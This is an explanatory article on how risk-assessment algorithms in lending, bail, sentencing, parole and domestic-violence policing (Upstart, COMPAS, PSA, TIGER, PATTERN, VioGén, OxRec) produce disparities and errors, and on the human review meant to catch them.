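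Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by the average admission test scores of their incoming students and started grouping them by the average income of their graduates. It also adjusted the incomes for "minority-serving" colleges, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group, so a college where 79% of students are Black would get no adjustment. Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

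Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no quantitative evidence that any single variable was a "close proxy" for race, national origin, sex or age. A close proxy is a variable that is useful in the model solely or largely because it tracks a protected trait, so a borrower's college could pass the test and still partly stand in for race. The method also could not detect combinations of variables that together act as a proxy.

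Relman Colfax found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. It treated a gap as large enough to matter if one group's approval rate was less than 90% of the other's, for example 44% against 50%. The comparison did not by itself show illegal discrimination because, as NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) noted, it did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness. Upstart replied in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* that such gaps are "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". The tests covered the model's output, and it is unknown how often a person reviewed an application before the decision took effect.

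The monitors then looked for a model that would narrow the gap and still predict well. They found one they thought would probably have been viable, but Upstart disagreed about how to judge its accuracy. Suppose the existing model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of 2 points, and the alternative scores 79. Relman Colfax would accept the alternative because 79 is within the existing model's margin of error. Upstart would measure the difference between the two models directly, and would reject the alternative if it were worse by 1 point with a margin of error of only 0.3.

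Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is less accurate than another, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters in practice. Upstart argued that it matters because the lenders and investors who supply its money are highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax found that the alternative model performed almost identically to the existing one at predicting defaults alone, though Upstart also needs to predict early repayment.

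Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including testing for gaps before every model update, but the two sides never agreed on this one. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might accept a stricter standard than its own, but warned that lenders may rarely or never adopt a less discriminatory model if it must exactly match the existing model's accuracy.

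## Scoring defendants for bail and sentencing

Criminal courts use risk assessment tools mainly before trial, when a judge decides whether a defendant must wait in jail, and after a conviction, when a judge chooses the sentence. Parole boards use similar scores when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. In the best-known disputes, the failures happened where a judge or board made the decision and could depart from the score. Elsewhere, the law ties the outcome directly to the score.

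### How COMPAS produces a score

Most of the argument has been about COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The US company Northpointe developed it and now does business as equivant. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe the method from the company's own documentation:

1. Staff fill in a questionnaire of 137 items, using the defendant's criminal record and an interview. Some items are counts, such as past arrests. Others are matters of opinion, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.
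2. A program combines related answers into subscales, such as "history of violence" or "substance abuse".
3. The program multiplies each subscale by a weight, adds the results and subtracts an amount for the defendant's age. The total is the raw score.
4. The program compares the raw score with those of a reference group and converts it to a whole number from 1 to 10.

A score of 8 means that the defendant falls in the eighth decile of the reference group, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

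The number 137 also misleads people. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company explains that most of the items identify a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The documented formula for the violence score has only five terms:

raw score = −(*w*₁ × age) − (*w*₂ × age at first arrest) + (*w*₃ × history of violence) + (*w*₄ × problems with school and work) + (*w*₅ × history of noncompliance)

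Northpointe keeps the weights secret, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the raw score falls by 0.1 for each year of age and 0.05 for each year of age at first arrest. It rises by 1 for each point for past violence, and by 0.5 for each point for problems with school and work or for breaking the terms of probation. A 19-year-old first arrested at 15 has never been violent, but has 4 points for school and work and 2 for probation. His raw score is −1.9 − 0.75 + 0 + 2 + 1, or 0.35. A 45-year-old first arrested at 30 has 2 points for violence and none for school and work or probation, so his raw score is −4.5 − 1.5 + 2, or −4. The younger man gets the higher violence score, although only the older man has been violent.

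Wisconsin's Department of Corrections tells its staff that someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offense. The 2016 court opinion *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (FindLaw copy) includes this warning. Such a score may still be a sound prediction, because young people reoffend more often, but a judge who sees a tall bar marked "violent" on a chart could easily mistake it for a record of violence.

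Rudin and colleagues call COMPAS the product of years of sociological study, and it is not machine learning in the modern sense. They found signs that its scores don't follow the documented formula. The formula changes the score by a fixed amount for each year of age, but the effect of age seemed to shrink as defendants got older.

In Wisconsin, the judge receives the score as an attachment to the presentence investigation report, a background report that the court orders after a conviction. Three bars show the risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, staff usually complete the questionnaire within a day of a person arriving in jail, and judges use the score mainly to decide whether to release the person before trial.

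### ProPublica's study of Broward County

The best-known test of COMPAS is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, from 2016. The journalists used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75% of them.

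The analysis measured whether each person was arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The main comparison covers 7,214 people and counts anyone with a score of 5 or more as flagged.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
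| Scored low, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasized the two middle rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were, it had given low scores to a far larger share of white defendants than Black defendants.

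The scores were also not very accurate for anyone. Only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to commit a violent crime were charged with one within two years.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe based its defense on the last row. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company says that the journalists chose statistics that ignore the two groups' different reoffending rates, and that its scores are equally accurate for both. Among flagged defendants, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a judge can draw nearly the same conclusion from a flag for either group.

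Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp came to a similar view from the same data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% of those with medium scores, and 73% and 75% of those with high scores. By this measure, COMPAS was close to calibrated. The remaining differences suggest it slightly understated the risk for Black defendants.

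Flores and colleagues also object that Northpointe designed these scales for people on probation or parole, whereas ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it applies at least as much to Broward County, which was using the scales on people awaiting trial.

Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica replied that the gap between Black and white defendants grew when it counted only scores of 8 or more. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were then three times as likely to be flagged as white defendants. ProPublica had also compared defendants with similar criminal histories, ages and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

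The second argument is weaker than the first. Rudin and colleagues note that if ProPublica misjudged how COMPAS uses age, part of an age effect could look like a race effect. ProPublica's calculation sorts people into three age bands, so it treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. When Rudin and colleagues removed their own estimate of the age effect, they found that the score did not necessarily depend on race. The COMPAS formula is secret and they had to guess at parts of it, so their finding is also uncertain.

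ProPublica's answer also wrongly said that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows that 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, against 63% of Black defendants. ProPublica had relied on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score should change an earlier estimate of someone's risk. A higher score raised the estimate more for white defendants, but they started from a lower rate and still ended up slightly below Black defendants.

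### The reoffenders ProPublica should have left out

Neither side noticed a flaw in the data. The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so the journalists could follow people for two full years only if the county had scored them by April 1, 2014. They correctly left out people scored later who had not reoffended, but kept 998 people scored later who had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found the error by plotting defendants' scoring dates.

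Removing those 998 people lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. The share of reoffenders with low scores stayed at 28% for Black defendants and rose from 48% to 49% for white defendants.

The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding intact, but it shows that COMPAS's flags were less reliable than they had appeared. The share of flagged people who reoffended drops from 61% to 52%, so a judge who treated a flag as a prediction of a new arrest would have been wrong almost half the time. The share falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. Northpointe had used the same faulty data in its defense, so it too overstated the flags' reliability.

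### Why both sides can be right

ProPublica and Northpointe measured different things, and a tool can do equally well for two groups on one measure but not on the other. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 40% of the people who reoffend. The groups differ only in their reoffending rates, which are 50% for the first and 30% for the second.

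| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and reoffend (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged (so that 60% reoffend) | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The tool treats a flag as equally serious in both groups, yet a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first. The general formula is:

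false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the group's reoffending rate, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. For the first group, the formula gives (0.5/0.5) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6, or 40%. For the second, only the first factor changes, to 0.3/0.7, which gives 17%.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived this formula. She and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the same conflict affects any tool that makes errors when two groups reoffend at different rates. If flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups.

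If COMPAS had been equally reliable for both groups, with the overall values of *v* and *m* from ProPublica's data, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so the difference in rates of new arrests accounts for about three quarters of the Broward gap. According to Rudin and colleagues, a score based only on age would do no better by ProPublica's standard.

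The gap still harmed Black defendants, because those who would not have reoffended were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged. The county could have equalized the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants. But flagged Black defendants would then have been more likely to reoffend than flagged white defendants, and COMPAS would have missed more of the Black defendants who reoffended. Someone at the county has to choose between these options, which means deciding which errors matter most.

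The formula also takes the reoffending rates as given, and the Broward rates measured new arrests. Suppose 60% of each group commits a new crime, but police catch half the offenders in one group and five out of six in the other. The arrest rates would be 30% and 50%, as in the example, even though both groups offended at the same rate. A tool that predicted arrests equally well for both would overstate the second group's risk of reoffending relative to the first's. The Broward records can't show how much of the difference in arrest rates came from differences in who gets caught, and Northpointe's defense doesn't address this problem.

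### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in July 2016, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. According to the ruling, prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any role in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

Loomis's presentence report rated him high on all three COMPAS risk scores. It also said that risk scores are not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

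He asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds, and the court rejected all of them:

- **Accuracy.** Loomis argued that he couldn't check a score whose formula was secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report, and could argue that the resulting score was wrong.
- **Individual treatment.** He argued that the score judged him by what similar people had done. The court accepted that this would be a problem if the score had decided the case, but held that a judge may consider it along with other evidence.
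- **Sex.** He objected that COMPAS takes account of whether a defendant is a man or a woman. The court held that this makes the scores more accurate.

ProPublica's data support the court on the last point. Broward County did not use Northpointe's separate version of the score for women, and 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who assumed that a high score meant the same risk for both sexes would have been too harsh on the women.

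The court's reasoning on accuracy is less convincing. Checking the answers behind a score is useful, but a defendant who finds a mistake cannot tell whether it added one point or six.

The court did place conditions on future use. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores, on the ground that the method is its property.
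- The scores compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to confirm that they work for people in Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Users must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

Judges must also keep in mind that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders rather than particular people. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not settle that question. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

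These rules are hard to apply. If a judge decides that an offender can't live safely in the community, the offender will usually go to prison, so the permitted use and the forbidden one can lead to the same result. The warnings also include no guidance on how much to discount a score, so a judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or as a 5. A judge could also rely on the score and still comply with the rules by listing a few other reasons afterward.

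It is unclear whether the score affected Loomis's sentence. The judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. His account may be biased because he was defending his own decision, but he had other substantial reasons for the sentence. In particular, he gave heavy weight to the shooting charges, even though prosecutors had dropped them as part of the plea agreement. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

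### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

The Wisconsin court assumed that a person who can see the answers can get a wrong one corrected. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer and proved that it mattered, but still couldn't get it changed. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer he had written to for help, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

By July 2016, Rodríguez had spent 26 years in prison for his part in an armed robbery that left a man dead. He was 16 when police arrested him. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, and had a job and a place to live waiting for him. The parole board turned him down that month, citing among its concerns his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

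New York's version of COMPAS uses a prisoner's official disciplinary record, but in question 19 the evaluator separately judges whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". The evaluator had ticked "yes" for Rodríguez.

Rodríguez couldn't look up how much this answer counted, so he compared his COMPAS report with those of other prisoners. One man had the same answers except for question 19. Staff later changed another man's answer from "yes" to "no", and his score dropped from 8 to 1. Paired job applications expose a hidden hiring rule in the same way, but Rodríguez had to find his pairs among people he knew in prison.

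He complained in writing to a supervisor. In September 2016 a rehabilitation coordinator replied that the answer "should be changed" and that the original assessment should not go to the board again, but no new assessment followed. He wrote to lawyers and, after New Year, filed a formal grievance. Nobody corrected the score, and he went before the board with it again in January 2017.

At least three people or bodies could have prevented this:

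- The evaluator could have compared the answer with the disciplinary record before submitting it.
- The board could have noticed in July that a high score for misconduct didn't fit a prisoner with ten clean years, and asked for an explanation.
- The coordinator, who agreed that the answer was wrong, could have made sure that somebody ran the assessment again.

Wexler's account doesn't explain why the prison never followed through. Secrecy kept Rodríguez from showing the board what his score would have been with the right answer, but it doesn't explain the delay after September, when the prison's own coordinator had accepted the correction. The missing step was administrative, and apparently nobody had a deadline for completing it.

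The board granted Rodríguez parole in January anyway. One commissioner remarked that he had been 16 at the time of the crime and was still young enough to rebuild his life. The board had been free to set the score aside all along. The error probably delayed his parole by about six months, though the board might have refused him in July for other reasons. A slide in the New Mexico Legislature's *Transparency and Fairness in Algorithms and Criminal Justice* (2020) says the board reversed itself two years later, but that doesn't fit the dates Wexler gives.

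### Lamonte Mims and the missing two points

A wrong input can also make a defendant look safer. In July 2017 a San Francisco judge released 19-year-old Lamonte Mims after an arrest for gun possession. Five days later Mims and Fantasy Decuir robbed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, and Decuir shot and killed French. Both are serving life sentences without parole, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*.

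The tool in this case was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation created and gives to courts for free. It is much simpler than COMPAS. Staff add up points for nine factors, such as age and past convictions, and the total puts the defendant in a colored zone. Mims scored 6, which put him in the orange zone, where the tool recommends release with conditions. He should have received two more points for an earlier stay in jail in neighboring San Mateo County, according to KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*. Those points would have put him in the red zone, where the tool recommends against release.

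Accounts differ on why the points were left out. The Voice of San Francisco, a local outlet that is highly critical of the program, blames counties that don't share their data. But the head of the Pretrial Diversion Project, the nonprofit that calculated the scores, said a staff member had miscounted Mims's days in jail. KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder* (2017) reports that she promised to retrain staff in how to read jail sentences on criminal records. This suggests that the information was available and somebody misread it.

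The nonprofit, the prosecutor and the judge all handled Mims's score in the week after his arrest on July 4. The nonprofit could have had a second person add up the points. The prosecutor could have caught the mistake at the hearing on July 11, but he told the judge that the assessment "appears to take into consideration all of the materials in my file". He didn't oppose release, and asked only that Mims report four times a week, at least at first. The judge should have had the criminal record as well as the score, and could have detained Mims whatever the score was, but she followed the recommendation.

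Nobody corrected the score in time, apparently because everyone involved assumed it was right. The nonprofit's head later stressed that the score was only one part of a larger packet that included the criminal record. That is true, but it does not mean anyone compared the record with the score.

Mims also had no reason to complain. Rodríguez spent months hunting for an error that kept him in prison, but only the prosecutor or the court has a reason to look for an error in a defendant's favor. A spokesman for the district attorney told the US radio network NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions", so the office already had grounds to check them.

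The correct score might not have saved French, since the judge could still have released Mims from the red zone. One killing also can't show whether the tool makes the public less safe overall. But the case does show that an open formula is not enough to prevent mistakes. Anyone with Mims's record and the PSA's scoring rules could have found the missing points, and after the killing people did. Finding such a mistake in a COMPAS score would have been difficult. Rudin and colleagues found many people in the Broward data with long criminal histories and low scores, but couldn't tell whether those scores were errors.

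### How widely courts use these tools

Pretrial risk assessment tools are widely used in the US, though most of the available figures are several years old. An undated tally by Movement Alliance Project, a campaign group, counted 267 jurisdictions with such a tool. In 68% of them, the tool gives a single score for the risks of missing court and of a new arrest. A judge can't tell from a high combined score whether the defendant needs a reminder about the court date or is dangerous.

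The PSA spread quickly. Two states and 29 counties were using it when Mims was released in 2017, and by 2020 the New Mexico presentation listed four states and about 40 other jurisdictions. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. Michigan also includes COMPAS in presentence reports, and its Department of Corrections issued a manual for them, *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017).

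San Francisco's court announced in May 2026 that it planned to end its 50-year partnership with the Pretrial Diversion Project later that year, according to The Voice of San Francisco's *How San Francisco's Pretrial Diversion Program Led to the Murders*. Replacing the nonprofit would change who adds up the points, but the court would still need someone to check the total against the defendant's criminal record before each hearing.

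## Risk scores that decide parole, release and police protection

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis and the parole board that heard Glenn Rodríguez were free to disregard the risk score. Louisiana's parole board lost that freedom in August 2024 and can now parole only prisoners with a low rating on a risk assessment tool. Federal prisoners generally need a low rating to use their credits toward early release. Police in Spain may change a computed rating but rarely do. Dutch probation officers disagreed with the computed ratings fairly often, yet their software used the wrong formulas for seven years before anyone noticed.

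### A low rating as a condition of parole

The Louisiana tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. According to a 2025 investigation by ProPublica and Verite News, the state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it about ten years ago with a $1.75 million federal grant. Its makers wanted prisons to give the most counseling, therapy and job training to the people most likely to reoffend. Officials began using the ratings in parole decisions in 2018.

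The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) made a low-risk rating one of five conditions a prisoner must meet before the board may grant parole. The other four concern what the prisoner has done in prison: no major disciplinary offense for 36 months, 100 hours of pre-release classes where the prison offers them, drug treatment if it applies, and a course such as literacy or job skills. The rating must come from a "validated risk assessment instrument" that the head of the corrections department has approved. The act doesn't name TIGER, set the cut-off between low and moderate risk, or provide a way to contest a rating.

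Under the old law, whose wording the bill also shows, a prisoner with a low rating who met the other conditions could get parole with two votes out of three. A prisoner with a moderate rating needed all three. Lawmakers now require a unanimous vote for everyone and have made people without a low rating ineligible for parole.

Calvin Alexander, who was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offenses. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. Two months before his September 2024 hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible for parole because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. By mid-December, the state had canceled at least 70 hearings for the same reason. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have a moderate or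 high rating, although some of them could not have applied for parole anyway.

Most of the inputs that ProPublica lists are facts about a prisoner's past:

- the crimes the person committed
- work history before prison
- age at first arrest
- any marijuana convictions
- earlier parole revocations

After a 1994 conviction for drug possession, Alexander once broke parole by drinking and staying out past curfew. Parole revocations weigh heavily in the score, and he can't undo one. None of the inputs reflects what he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself.

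Fixed facts can still predict reoffending. They were a sensible basis for TIGER's original use, which was helping staff decide who should get drug treatment, but a parole board deciding years later also needs to know how that treatment went.

Work history and drug convictions may also be proxies for race and poverty. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia's law school, told ProPublica that Black and white people use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for drug use more often because they patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily. Nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners are Black. ProPublica does not break down the ratings by race, so the size of any disparate impact is unknown.

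### What the parole board can no longer do

Alonzo Allen had the same rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history. He was serving 40 years for drug offenses and for carrying a gun, and the state had revoked his parole twice. When he went before the board in 2021, his warden praised the work he had done on his addictions and noted that he kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later, he was sober and driving a truck full-time, and he had not violated his parole.

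Allen's success doesn't prove that his rating was wrong. If 40 of every 100 people with a moderate rating reoffend, he may have been one of the 60 who don't. The rating can't separate the two groups, because everyone in both has the same one. The board had a chance of telling them apart because it could hear from the warden and question Allen, but under the 2024 law he would never have reached the hearing.

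The board's discretion before 2024 was flawed too, because the weight of a moderate rating depended partly on who sat on the panel. Former members told ProPublica that some of their colleagues had always refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high rating. Because these prisoners needed a unanimous vote, one such member on a panel was enough to block parole. Another former member, the retired judge Tony Marabella, cared more about a prisoner's record in prison. The new law at least treats everyone with a moderate rating alike.

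A low risk score used to count somewhat in a prisoner's favor. LSU, which helped build TIGER, reported that Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of his low score. A low score now gets a prisoner no further than a hearing, where a single panel member can block release. Atlanta Black Star's *'I Didn't Know What to Do'* (2026) describes the case of Tiffany Woods, whom a judge had convicted of murder after her infant son died of malnutrition. Two panel members supported her release, citing her low risk rating among other things, but the third voted no, and she stayed in prison.

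### Louisiana's case for the rule

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told a committee that unrealistic petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. He wanted to "make the system run more efficiently and effectively". ProPublica objects that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because the number of applicants waiting could have grown while hearings fell. Figures on how many were waiting would settle the question.

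Supporters also cite public safety. Governor Jeff Landry said that people released early "come back into the system again and again". But state figures reported in Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) show that 22.2% of parolees returned within five years, compared with 40.3% of people who served their full sentences. These figures are good evidence that parolees were not an unusually dangerous group, but poor evidence that parole itself prevents crime, because the board chose the people it thought least likely to reoffend.

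The board freed 185 prisoners in Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before. TIGER can explain only part of the drop. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and releases per 100 hearings fell from 48 to 26. At the old rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so fewer hearings account for roughly three-quarters of the drop. Hearings fell partly because prisoners now need a longer clean record. The board's director, Francis Abbott, also says that many prisoners with easier cases had already been released under earlier reforms. The new rules took effect seven months into the two-year period.

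A court may strike down the law if it is challenged. The US Constitution forbids states from increasing the sentence for a crime after it was committed, and Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the law appears to do this. Parole has traditionally been part of the sentence, and prisoners like Alexander can no longer earn a chance at it.

### Federal prisoners in the wrong risk category

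Congress tied release to a score less strictly in the First Step Act of 2018, which lets federal prisoners earn credits toward early release by working or taking classes. NCJA's *Racial disparities still plague federal inmate release effort*, a news item from a criminal justice association, explains that only prisoners with a minimum or low risk rating can benefit. The rating comes from PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. A warden can make an exception by approving a petition from a prisoner with a higher rating.

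PATTERN scores prisoners on two scales, according to Prison Professors, a website that advises prisoners. One predicts any new arrest within three years of release and the other an arrest for a violent offense. Each scale has four levels, and the higher result counts, so someone who is "low" on the general scale and "medium" on the violence scale is rated "medium". A mistake on either scale can therefore prevent a prisoner from being released earlier.

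The Justice Department rushed to finish the first version of the tool to meet a deadline from Congress. GPB's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022), a transcript of an NPR investigation, reports that the department found mathematical and human errors and made corrections, but about 14,000 people still ended up in the wrong category. Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) traces part of the trouble to "typos" in the prison bureau's scoring sheets. As a result, staff scored prisoners with a tool that differed from the one the attorney general had approved.

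The two points missing from Lamonte Mims's total changed only his score, but an error in a scoring sheet changes the score of everyone assessed with it. As with The Princeton Review's price list, checking results one at a time would not reveal the error, so someone has to compare the sheet with the approved formula.

According to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, the First Step Act requires the department to review PATTERN, the act's risk assessment tool, every year and publish the results. The corrected points and cut-offs appear in the institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*. In a later review, the institute said it had published four. Louisiana's 2024 act calls for a "validated" tool but has no such review requirement.

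Fixing the fault took longer than finding it. According to WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022), the written version of NPR's report, Attorney General Merrick Garland had to approve a new version of the tool before the Justice Department would reassess the 14,000 people. The department also considered moving the cut-offs so that more prisoners would qualify. That would help people just above the old line but leave the ranking of prisoners unchanged. According to NCJA's *DOJ tweaks risk assessment tool to help minority prisoners*, the department said the new version would "neither exacerbate nor solve" PATTERN's racial bias. The earlier NCJA item adds that PATTERN had underestimated the risk of violent reoffending for some prisoners of color, so the errors did not all work against them.

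### Spain's ratings for women who report abuse

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer asks her a set of questions, such as whether the man has shown controlling behavior. The officer enters the answers into VioGén, a system the interior ministry has run since 2007, which rates her risk of further abuse. The rating guides how much protection she gets, so a rating that is too low can leave her in danger.

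Officers may change the rating if the evidence warrants it. Officials told the New York Times that officers accept it about 95% of the time, in an investigation The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas, a Spanish auditing firm, found the same percentage using limited data, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022).

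That figure suggests that the review is nominal but doesn't prove it, because an officer who has just interviewed a frightened woman may honestly agree with most ratings. It would help to know how often officers raised a rating of "negligible" or "low".

Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes the Times's account of Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid whom VioGén rated as low risk in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

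A low rating can also influence a judge. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a court to forbid her children's father to see them. The judge refused, partly because the police had estimated a low risk. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both children. The police and the judge had both reviewed the danger before the children went to his home, but if the judge relied on the police and the police relied on the software, the judge's review added little.

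The Star reports that at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Most women get a low rating, so this count alone does not show that the ratings are worthless. According to The Living Library, 83% of the women in Spain's 92,000 active cases were in the groups rated as facing little risk.

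| Rating | Share of active cases | Share of the 98 killings |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83% | 56% |
| Medium or above | 17% | 44% |

By these figures, a woman with a higher rating was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one with a lower rating. This estimate is rough because it compares one year's caseload with killings over many years. It may also understate how well VioGén ranks risk, since police gave women with higher ratings more protection. So the ratings are informative, and AlgorithmWatch found nobody who thought Spain would be better off without the system. But if a group is large enough, it can include most of the victims even when its average risk is low.

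The figures on repeat abuse are a better guide to what a low rating means for an individual woman. About 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk, or about one in seven, reported further harm. An officer would be wrong to treat a low rating as a sign that the risk is remote.

Outsiders have had trouble checking VioGén further. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that Eticas, a firm run by Gemma Galdón-Clavell, offered in 2018 to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry didn't approve the plan. Eticas instead used interviews with survivors and public court data. Most published research on VioGén is fairly positive, but The Markup notes that critics object to how closely the researchers worked with the government.

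In 2025, Spain introduced a redesigned system, VioGén 2, and dropped the misleading label "negligible". This change protects women only if a "low" rating now brings more help than "negligible" did, because under the old system a woman rated low, as Hemid was, could go home without any help.

A second look at the roughly 76,000 cases rated low would need relatively few officers. Spending 15 minutes on each, which is enough to notice an answer that doesn't fit the rating, would take about 19,000 hours, or roughly 11 officers working for a year.

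### Seven years of swapped formulas in the Netherlands

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, courts and prisons about suspects and offenders. From 2018 they had to use OxRec, a tool from Oxford University that estimates the chance of reoffending within two years from 13 facts about a person. They used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the program's code in 2025 and found that it had never worked as intended. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") describes three faults in the software:

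- Programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everyone else. The tool therefore made prisoners look safer than it should have and other people more dangerous.
- The software treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner. For this group the two mistakes canceled out, because the swap gave them the prisoners' formula after all.
- The weight for drug problems was 0.512, when the published figure was 0.571. This made the estimates for people with drug problems too low.

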